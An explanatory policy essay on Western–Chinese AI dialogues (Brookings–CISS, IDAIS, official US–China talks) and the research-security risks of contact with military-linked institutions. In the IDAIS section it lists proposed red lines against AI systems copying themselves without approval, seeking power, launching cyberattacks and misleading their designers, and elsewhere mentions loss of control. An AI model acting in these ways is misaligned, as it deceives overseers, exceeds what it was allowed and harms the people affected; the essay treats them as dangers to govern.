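# Should Western scientists hold AI dialogues with Chinese institutions linked to the military?

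## What are these dialogues, and how close are the Chinese participants to the military?

Since 2019, experts from the United States and Europe have held unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the meetings deal with AI in weapons and military decision-making, others with the danger that very capable systems could help terrorists or escape human control. The Chinese participants come mostly from state universities, think tanks and technology companies. Some of these institutions also work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, or for the security services. Supporters hope that the meetings lower the risk of a crisis and make official agreements easier to reach. Critics fear that the meetings leak knowledge, serve Chinese intelligence and make the Chinese government look respectable. Much of this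 disagreement depends on which kind of meeting is being discussed and who exactly takes part for the Chinese side.

### Dialogue and joint research

Diplomats sort such meetings by whether officials take part. Track I dialogues are talks between governments. The United States and China held their first on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Lee recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a new series of official talks and a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with private experts, and Track II dialogues include only private experts. Xu and Sun use these definitions in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024). Sun is a fellow of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS has held Track II talks on AI and national security with the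 Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019.

In practice, the dialogues don't fit these labels neatly. Xiao and Zhu (2024), two other CISS scholars, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that both think tanks invited official observers to the Brookings talks and sent summary reports to government departments. No participant negotiates for a state, but participants should assume that both states learn what they discussed. Supporters consider this the purpose of the dialogues, but it is a problem for anyone worried about intelligence collection.

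Critics often confuse dialogues with joint research. In a dialogue, people compare views about risks and rules. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, brought Chinese and European experts together four times in 2024 and 2025. According to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), the experts worked through one scenario in which a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. In joint research, people do technical work together, sharing data, methods and code and co-authoring papers. Strider (2025), a company that sells intelligence on such risks, counted nearly 400 publications that British researchers had written with colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It lists hypersonics and anti-jamming communications among the topics of British collaboration with PLA institutions. A discussion of a hypothetical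 scenario need not give engineers results they can use, as a paper on anti-jamming does.

Much of the evidence critics cite against contact with Chinese institutions, including congressional investigators' findings, concerns joint research. *Dozens of American universities maintain partnerships with Chinese military-linked entities*, a Washington Examiner analysis, also covers joint research and lists Tsinghua and Peking University among the most common partners.

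Still, supporters also blur the distinction between dialogue and collaboration. Xu and Sun suggest that a broader dialogue could lead to joint projects on algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 called for visiting-researcher programmes. Critics may fairly ask what the organisers of any dialogue want it to lead to.

### Degrees of military connection

The phrase "PLA-linked" covers anything from belonging to the army to employing one retired officer. The range is this wide partly because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian research and industry serve the armed forces and vice versa. The policy has given many civilian institutions some defence work.

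The institutions with the closest military ties are part of the PLA itself, such as the National University of Defense Technology, which the US government has sanctioned. Contact with such institutions has a poor history. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to universities abroad between 2007 and 2017, some of them under civilian cover.

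The "Seven Sons of National Defence", which include Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, are one step removed from the military. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry, runs them. They enrol civilians and teach ordinary subjects, but weapons research is central to their work. ASPI put all seven in its highest risk category when it first published its ratings in 2019, The Canberra Times reported.

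Tsinghua is one of many civilian universities in China that also do defence research. More than 150 Chinese universities have held clearances for classified work, according to *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, an article on ASPI's own site, The Strategist. The article reports that Tsinghua has at least eight defence laboratories, including one that works on air-to-air missiles, and that in 2013 China's nuclear weapons programme sponsored 40 Tsinghua doctoral students, who had to work for the programme after graduating. Analysts have also traced cyberattacks, including some on Tibetan dissidents, to Tsinghua's servers, though that does not show who launched them. The newsletter *CounterCurrent* also lists a military AI laboratory at Tsinghua, which would be directly relevant to the talks. But the same list includes the PLA Rocket Force University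 of Engineering, which is a separate military academy, so the list needs checking.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, publishes on foreign policy and receives foreign scholars. Western analysts have long identified it as a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The ministry is not part of the PLA, so "military-linked" is the wrong description of CICIR. Still, a visitor who worries about being used as a source of intelligence has more reason for caution there than in most university departments.

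### What the ASPI ratings measure

ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker uses such ties to rate more than 180 institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk. According to *The 2025 expansion*, ASPI's analysts count defence laboratories and defence research topics, and consider partnerships with arms makers, the government agency that supervises the institution, and known cases of espionage or other misconduct. The rating reflects how close an institution is to the military and security apparatus, and therefore the risk that a foreign partner's research ends up serving China's military modernisation. ASPI currently rates Harbin Institute of Technology very high and Peking University, a civilian institution, high. The ratings also involve judgement. Shanghai University is rated high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial claims at sea, which are of little relevance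 to an AI scientist.

Because the ratings apply to whole institutions, a foreign-policy centre and a missile laboratory on the same campus receive the same grade, which is a serious weakness when deciding whether to attend a dialogue. ASPI says the tracker is not a blacklist or a tool for profiling individuals, and that users should weigh a rating against what they plan to do; a small college looking for a summer language course faces less risk than a research university. The tracker can also miss real ties because it leaves out private companies, gives the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences profiles but no ratings, and depends on public Chinese sources, some of which disappeared after the first edition came out.

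Funding and access both affect how much weight the ratings can carry in public argument. The US State Department helped to fund the tracker's 2019 launch, although ASPI says it produces the tracker independently. ASPI now charges for access. Its *Help & Support* page lists three free profiles (Harbin, Peking and Shanghai), so a scientist invited by Tsinghua has to pay to see how ASPI rates the university.

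### Where CISS stands

CISS, a think tank within Tsinghua, opened on 7 November 2018. Its leading figure is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that she is one of the highest-ranking women in that ministry's history. She and John Allen, a retired American four-star officer, started the Brookings talks. CISS also has retired officers, and the best known abroad is Zhou Bo, a former PLA senior colonel who worked on military diplomacy at the defence ministry and signs his articles in the Western press as a CISS senior fellow. People with such careers are common on both sides. Xu and Sun complain that most participants in Track II talks on AI are foreign-policy and military professionals, and that technical experts are scarce.

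CISS says it does research for government ministries, and names those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. It does not name the defence ministry, though it does not present the list as complete. Its summary of the European talks recommends inviting defence and foreign-policy representatives as observers. More generally, Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and point out that university presidents are usually party officials.

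The documented facts are that CISS is a think tank led by a former senior diplomat, employs at least one retired officer, reports to government and shares a university with weapons laboratories. Given its reports to unnamed departments, it is reasonable to infer that remarks made at its meetings reach the PLA. Concluding that CISS collects technical knowledge for the laboratories would be far more speculative. None of the ties described here connects its staff with the missile research or the nuclear scholarships. On the scale above, CISS belongs with civilian universities that do defence research, and its own connection to the military is through diplomacy and policy advice.

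### How the Chinese participants explain the talks

CISS scholars give shared danger as the main reason to meet. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government under pressure could mistake a malfunction or an unintended cyber action for an attack, and retaliate. Xiao wants China and the United States to begin with narrow matters, such as misuse by terrorists and criminals, and to name emergency contact points. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying also urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. A CICIR essay of May 2026 warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both, and cautions that such views are not official policy.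 Tsinghua University also described a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in terms of shared risk.

Xiao thinks describing AI development as a "race" is harmful because it increases mistrust and gives developers an incentive to neglect safety. She also objects to American sanctions and export controls, and asks both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before an official dialogue.

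Nearly all of this has a counterpart in official statements. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" among countries, a remark that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. China's Commerce Ministry has attacked proposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies as a double standard. On export controls, a Western participant is therefore hearing a negotiating position of the Chinese state, and China has an obvious interest in arguing that there is no race, since the controls are meant to hold it back. The force of the warning about a misread malfunction, by contrast, does not depend on who gives it.

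The match is not complete, however. Xiao criticises Beijing for failing to set a clear agenda for the official talks. The CICIR authors hold that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world towards effective rules, whereas Ding put the United Nations at the centre. The government's tone has also varied. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of AI. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls the Foreign Ministry's response a sharp rebuke, and Lee reports that the ministry dismissed his proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Amodei had also described a race between democratic and authoritarian states, so the ministry may have been responding to that as much as to his warning about safety.

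### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) go further than Chinese officials do, and their backgrounds differ from those of the regulars at CISS. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, joined later. The series is now organised by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. Each meeting ends with a joint statement. The table draws on CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), IDAIS's own record, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua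 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, rapid shutdown of systems that cross a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five specific red lines |
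| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive their makers, red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

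The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most concrete. Under it, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
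- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to deny market access to developers from countries whose rules fall short. They put the burden of proof on developers and asked them to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they added early-warning thresholds that a model's capabilities would reach before it crossed a line. At that point the model would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asks states to treat safety as an area of technical cooperation separate from their wider rivalry, which means joint research as well as dialogue.

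The London signatories expressed more urgency, expecting that within a year people with little technical skill would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states have now.

These demands concern what AI systems can do, whoever owns them. The Brookings and European talks at CISS deal with how armed forces use AI, such as how a weapon identifies a target or how a commander should treat a machine's advice. The guest lists differ accordingly. IDAIS signatories have included university scientists, along with researchers and executives from ByteDance, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Anthropic. No one on the lists for the first four meetings gives a PLA affiliation. There is some overlap, though. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The scientists also met senior Chinese officials in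 Beijing and Shanghai, which brought those two gatherings close to Track 1.5.

IDAIS also has military connections. Yao, Zhang and Xue work at Tsinghua, which houses CISS and has defence laboratories, so a rule against contact with the university would exclude all of them. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist signed the Venice one. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company under export restrictions, alleging that its research served China's military modernisation, which Zhipu denied. Checking ASPI's tracker would not have revealed this alleged link, because the tracker focuses on universities and state bodies.

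## What have the talks achieved, and have they helped the two governments communicate?

The Brookings–CISS dialogue is the best place to look for results. It has run since 2019, and its participants have published some of their work. In that time, the two governments have reached several agreements on AI that can be compared with the experts' earlier discussions.

### Fourteen rounds

In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference, with a session on AI. Brookings staff then asked Fu Ying about holding a separate US–China dialogue, Xiao Qian recalled in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks for Brookings, said in the same webinar that he and his colleagues feared an arms race in which each country would build up military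 AI because the other seemed to be doing so, with hardly any contact between them on the subject.

The teams had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met by video during the pandemic. Their other meetings were mostly in third countries, including Germany in February 2024 and February 2025 and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025. The project has been funded by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

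Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American team. It also includes two former officials, Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, and R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao and Sun Chenghao take part for CISS, as do Dong Ting, who works on technology and security, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist based in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) records that more than 30 people attended the round in Dubai.

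The group published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole believes made it easier to speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Schneider then wrote hypothetical crises, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In later games, Chinese and American players were on the same team.

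### What the group has published

In September 2023 the two sides were working through 25 overlapping terms and planned a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In August 2024 they instead released two parallel glossaries, one by each team. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published that spring, had already explained that the teams would compare the definitions their own governments use rather than look for compromise wording.

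The word "weapon" shows why this is useful. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines a weapon as a device that directly kills enemy forces, destroys their facilities or defends against attack, and places supporting technology under a wider term, "weapons and equipment". The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines a "weapon system" as the weapon together with the related equipment, services and personnel it needs. Software that selects targets for a drone is clearly part of a weapon system under the American definition, but under the Chinese one it is arguably equipment rather than a weapon. The two governments could therefore both promise human control over "weapons" and mean different things. The glossaries identify this difference but don't resolve it, and progress has been slow. At the Munich round in February 2025, the teams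 proposed 20 more terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

In the group's jointly written paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides a military crisis into four phases. The crisis begins with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a provocative or dangerous way. The system then acts, the action does damage, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can fail too, and the crisis can escalate. Sisson asks which causes of a crisis the two governments should tackle first. Nobody can estimate the probabilities needed to rank them by risk, so she suggests either counting the foreseeable scenarios or starting with the systems closest to deployment.

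Kahl, Sun and Xiao each wrote a signed response, and the differences between them are informative. Kahl lists specific measures:

- notifying each other of exercises that involve drone swarms and other autonomous systems;
- exchanging principles for testing military AI, though not the code;
- requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons when ships or aircraft of the two countries meet in peacetime;
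- promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

He also explains that a verified treaty is unlikely because an observer can't easily tell a drone that runs AI software from one that doesn't, and inspections close enough to find out would raise fears of espionage. Sun proposes advance notice of deployments, which is similar to Kahl's first measure. He wants strict human control over nuclear command and the choice of targets, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems run with less supervision. Xiao devotes most of her response to mistrust between the two countries and to American technology restrictions. The paper isn't binding, but it shows that a former Pentagon official and a Chinese scholar independently favour some form of notification.

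Since then the emphasis has moved towards dangers from third parties. The CISS collection of June 2026, which has only Chinese authors, covers AI development and military uses in both countries. Xiao warns in it that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A few weeks later, Edelman said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries fear AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism by non-state actors. This is an easier subject than weapons, since neither side has to discuss its own forces. Sun, also writing in the CISS collection, advises the governments to build on principles they already share before entering substantive military talks.

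### How talks are supposed to prevent a crisis

If an American naval drone malfunctioned and damaged a Chinese patrol ship, officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack. Washington might send a message saying that the drone was under "human supervision" and that the collision was an accident. The argument for the glossaries is that this message would help only if the Chinese recipients knew what Americans mean by that phrase.

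They also need some idea of what the other side considers dangerous. Schneider found the choice of scenarios revealing because Americans and Chinese proposed different ones. The teams also disagree about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. In January 2025 Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, and Dong said many Chinese researchers were unconvinced that large language models were the only route. Schneider replied that leaders' beliefs are what matter in a crisis, since a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may let it make strategic decisions.

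According to Meserole, the early memos on failures also showed the Americans that their Chinese counterparts understood how AI goes wrong. A country that assumes its rival doesn't understand this will expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and so has a reason to cut corners too. The memos are good evidence of what the Chinese experts in the talks understood, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA understands. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two armed forces' approaches to AI differ, nobody answered until Schneider pointed out that no one present could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies and that the group was still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

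In the drone example, the two governments would also be better off with a warning procedure agreed in advance. Edelman argues that experts are well placed to design one, because officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion. A government can also disown whatever a private group suggests, so the group can test ideas that would be awkward as official proposals. He claims only that both sides want to avoid an unintended war, not that they trust each other. Hass adds that progress comes in jumps, after meetings at which nothing seems to happen. That may be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because a supporter can explain any unproductive round as preparation for a later one.

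Finally, people who have met for years can contact each other. Meserole thinks the dinners and side conversations before the pandemic kept the group together when it moved online. Such contacts could help an official interpret an ambiguous message. But the participants' public accounts don't describe anyone using them in a real crisis, so this part of the argument remains untested.

### The official talks

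Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023, and their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese delegates were foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Afterwards Washington said it had raised China's "misuse of AI", and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024). The two governments issued no joint statement. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda.

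This complicates the case for Track II. By then the Brookings and CISS teams had met nine times, partly to prepare the governments for direct talks, yet the governments still arrived to discuss different subjects. The most likely explanation is that private experts can tell officials what the other side thinks but cannot control whom a ministry sends or what it instructs them to demand.

Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* translates a Chinese account of the August 2024 talks between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The account pointed to a second round of the governments' AI dialogue, but that round didn't take place. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the period after Geneva as a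 two-year freeze in direct government contact on AI safety. The Brookings–CISS teams kept meeting throughout.

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi ended the freeze by agreeing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The first session was part of trade negotiations in the United States that September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced the AI incident channel and a further exchange of views. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, so the Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,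 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is unclear whether the next session took place. The White House had promised it "by November", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would be in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the session as scheduled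 for that month.

Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirm it, this would extend the Lima principle far beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. For now, the only evidence of the agreement is this one American official's description. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but mentions no military agreement. Chinese scholars, by contrast, routinely cite the Lima statement as a commitment by both leaders.

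### Did the experts bring about the nuclear statement?

Supporters of the Brookings–CISS dialogue cite the Lima statement as its main success. Kahl told the webinar audience that human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the glossary.

The order of events fits Kahl's and Forrest's accounts. In spring 2024, at least five months before Lima, Brookings reported that the two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The idea may also have reached officials through the official observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu describe. But neither Kahl nor Forrest names anyone who took the idea to the White House or to Xi's staff, or an official who acted on it. Forrest's version is particularly weak because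 the glossaries came out only three months before Lima, and agreeing that a human should decide on nuclear war doesn't require a shared definition of autonomy.

The statement has several other possible explanations. AI Safety in China traces it to the official talks in Geneva, which would mean that the "shambolic" meeting did achieve something. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China had to make a new commitment. Other private channels were also open. In August 2024 Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, took part in a separate Track II meeting on AI, where the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie led the American side, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). The promise was also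 easy to make, because it contains no means of verification and few leaders would want to hand this decision to a machine anyway.

At most, the evidence suggests that the experts gave American officials some reason to think Beijing would accept such a sentence. That could have mattered in a negotiation, but the governments might well have agreed on the same statement without the experts.

The agenda for the official talks due in November 2026 may be a second sign of influence. In Dubai a year earlier, the Brookings–CISS teams had worked on a system for grading AI risks and on what "loss of control" means. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, lists the same two topics among those for the official talks, followed by rules on which incidents the governments must report and how quickly. Officials may have taken up the experts' work,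 but the writer had talked to core participants in the US–China Track II talks and could equally have been repeating what the experts hoped for.

### Unanswered calls, outside pressure and missing engineers

A communication channel helps only if both governments are willing to use it. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Washington used it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. His ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. The refusal was therefore a political choice that better equipment or a clearer glossary would not have changed.

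This objection counts strongly against the claim that private contacts can stop a crisis under way. A professor at Tsinghua can't order a general to answer, and may be unwilling to talk if the leadership has decided on silence. The objection also applies to the AI incident channel. It counts less strongly against using private contacts to prepare for a crisis. Sun and Kahl both want procedures for working out whether an incident was a system failure or an attack, and Kahl would add a way to confirm that a voice or message on an official line is not an AI-made fake. If officials had agreed on these beforehand, they would depend less on talking in the first hours of a crisis. But only the governments can adopt such procedures, and they have announced none.

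Chris McGuire, another former Biden administration official, wants the official talks to be more ambitious and produce safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes and disputes his proposal. McGuire also favours strict controls on chip exports, so his approach combines narrow talks with pressure. The Carnegie Endowment likewise rejects any deal in which Washington relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises.

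Talks and pressure are easier to combine than Chinese participants suggest. Xiao told the webinar audience that each round of sanctions made the dialogue harder, but the dialogue survived. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and the presidents still met. McGuire's harder problem is that constraints on software are difficult to check, as Kahl found with military systems. An unofficial group cannot negotiate such constraints, but it could work on how to verify them, which would serve both McGuire's aim and his critics'.

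The group would need more engineers for that, and Sun himself has criticised their scarcity in Track II talks. The shortage mattered little when the teams were discussing how a navy would interpret an accident, which requires more knowledge of military procedure than of neural networks. It matters much more now that they are discussing loss of control and how to grade risks, because deciding which model behaviour should trigger an alert requires people who have tested such models. IDAIS includes such people, but it doesn't cover the military procedures that Brookings and CISS have spent seven years discussing.

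## Do the talks leak knowledge or serve Chinese intelligence?

Including more engineers would make the talks more useful, but engineers could also reveal more. A retired diplomat can reveal how US officials think about a crisis, but much of that is already published. Someone who tests unreleased models for an AI company knows what those models can do and something about how the company built them.

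### The case against contact

The research-security argument applies even if Chinese participants are sincere. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and military-civil fusion gives the armed forces a claim on civilian science. A Tsinghua professor may care deeply about AI safety and have no wish to help the PLA, but still can't safely refuse to answer if officials ask what the Americans said about testing.

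Critics also argue that researchers who meet in person pass on knowledge that papers leave out. A paper describes the method that worked, but seldom the ones that failed or the small adjustments that made the experiment work. Researchers mention these details, often without noticing, when a colleague asks a reasonable question.

The Republican-majority House Select Committee on China applied this reasoning to joint institutes in a September 2024 report, summarised by Kharon, a company that sells data on security risks. Committee staff examined the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute and two similar ventures involving Georgia Tech and the University of Pittsburgh. American academics spent long periods at such institutes, where they did research, trained students and worked with Chinese companies. Some also held Pentagon grants. The staff concluded that China was gaining the academics' expertise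 as well as their results. A critic can fairly extend this point to the dialogues, because an American who explains over dinner why a training method failed may save the listener months of work.

### What congressional investigators found

In September 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported, in *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money*, that Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners had produced more than 1,400 publications. About 800 involved direct collaboration with Chinese defence entities. The committee also gave a total of more than $2.5 billion, which appears to be the value of the projects, not money that reached China. One paper, on nanoscale optical devices, had co-authors at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the country's largest missile developer. One project, with Beihang University, studied high-stakes decisions in uncertain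 environments.

The announcement doesn't define "defense entity" or explain how staff counted the papers, but its examples are broad. Besides Beihang and the missile developer, it highlights Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Sun Yat-sen University, because China's defence-science agency, SASTIND, helps to run them. The House Select Committee on China used similar criteria a year later, when it asked the Pentagon to blacklist more institutions. Its letter, included in *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), nominates designated defence laboratories, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that are core defence partners, and universities that SASTIND co-administers or supports. If staff applied the same criteria in 2025, they could have counted a paper with a co-author from such a university's medical faculty the same way as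 one with a missile engineer.

The figures show that Pentagon-funded scientists worked with institutions that develop weapons, and that the Pentagon's checks didn't stop them. They can't show how much the PLA learned. They could overstate the damage, because Chinese engineers could have read the published papers without any collaboration, or understate it, because the figures leave out anything the co-authors learned in person.

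The committee's investigation of Harvard, published with the House education committee in August 2026, is more relevant to the dialogues because it also covers teaching. Investigators reviewed thousands of pages of documents and interviewed Harvard staff. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026), the university's public health school ran a seminar for health executives that a sanctioned Chinese paramilitary group "potentially attended". One of Harvard's lead compliance officials would not categorically rule out research with the Chinese military. The seminar finding is weak evidence of harm because the group's attendance is unconfirmed, but it points to a failing, since a host ought to know who attended. Organisers of a dialogue with 30 invited guests can keep track of attendance more easily, so they have less excuse for not knowing.

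No public evidence shows that anyone has leaked AI know-how at a Track II meeting on AI, or that Chinese intelligence has recruited a participant through one. Seven years of talks without such evidence is mildly reassuring, but no more than that, because the meetings are confidential and a successful operation would stay secret.

People have been recruited through other scholarly events. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, after which people who said they represented Chinese think tanks approached him. He went on to obtain reports from Americans with access to sensitive information, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty in a US court to acting as an illegal foreign agent. The House Select Committee on China's newer evidence also concerns personal inducements. The committee released over 700 pages of National Science Foundation investigation records with *How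 to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). They document undisclosed posts, payments from Chinese institutions and talent-recruitment programmes. An intelligence officer can look for such openings just by meeting the guests, even without a technical discussion.

### CISS is on the Pentagon's list

Under Section 1286 of a 2019 defence law, the Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that the Pentagon added CISS on 24 June 2025, alongside the PLA's National Defense University, the coast guard academy and several quantum-physics laboratories. That update named the centre, not Tsinghua as a whole. The University of Pittsburgh's copy of the following year's list still includes the centre.

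This is the most serious official finding against the Brookings talks' Chinese host, but it is hard to interpret. The Pentagon says it has confirmed that all 130 listed institutions engage in activities that make the theft or misuse of US-funded research more likely. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has not given its evidence against individual institutions. The concerns behind the list can include technology transfer and links to foreign military or intelligence bodies. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon knows of an operation at CISS or objects only to the retired officers and the reports to government.

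Kharon explains that the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution since the 2026 fiscal year began. The Pentagon has also warned researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may harm their eligibility for federal money. A scientist with a Pentagon grant should therefore ask whether joining a CISS dialogue counts as collaboration before accepting an invitation. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation announced its own ban, which also covers employees of restricted entities (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). By October, Pentagon audits had led to the end of more than 80 university collaborations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

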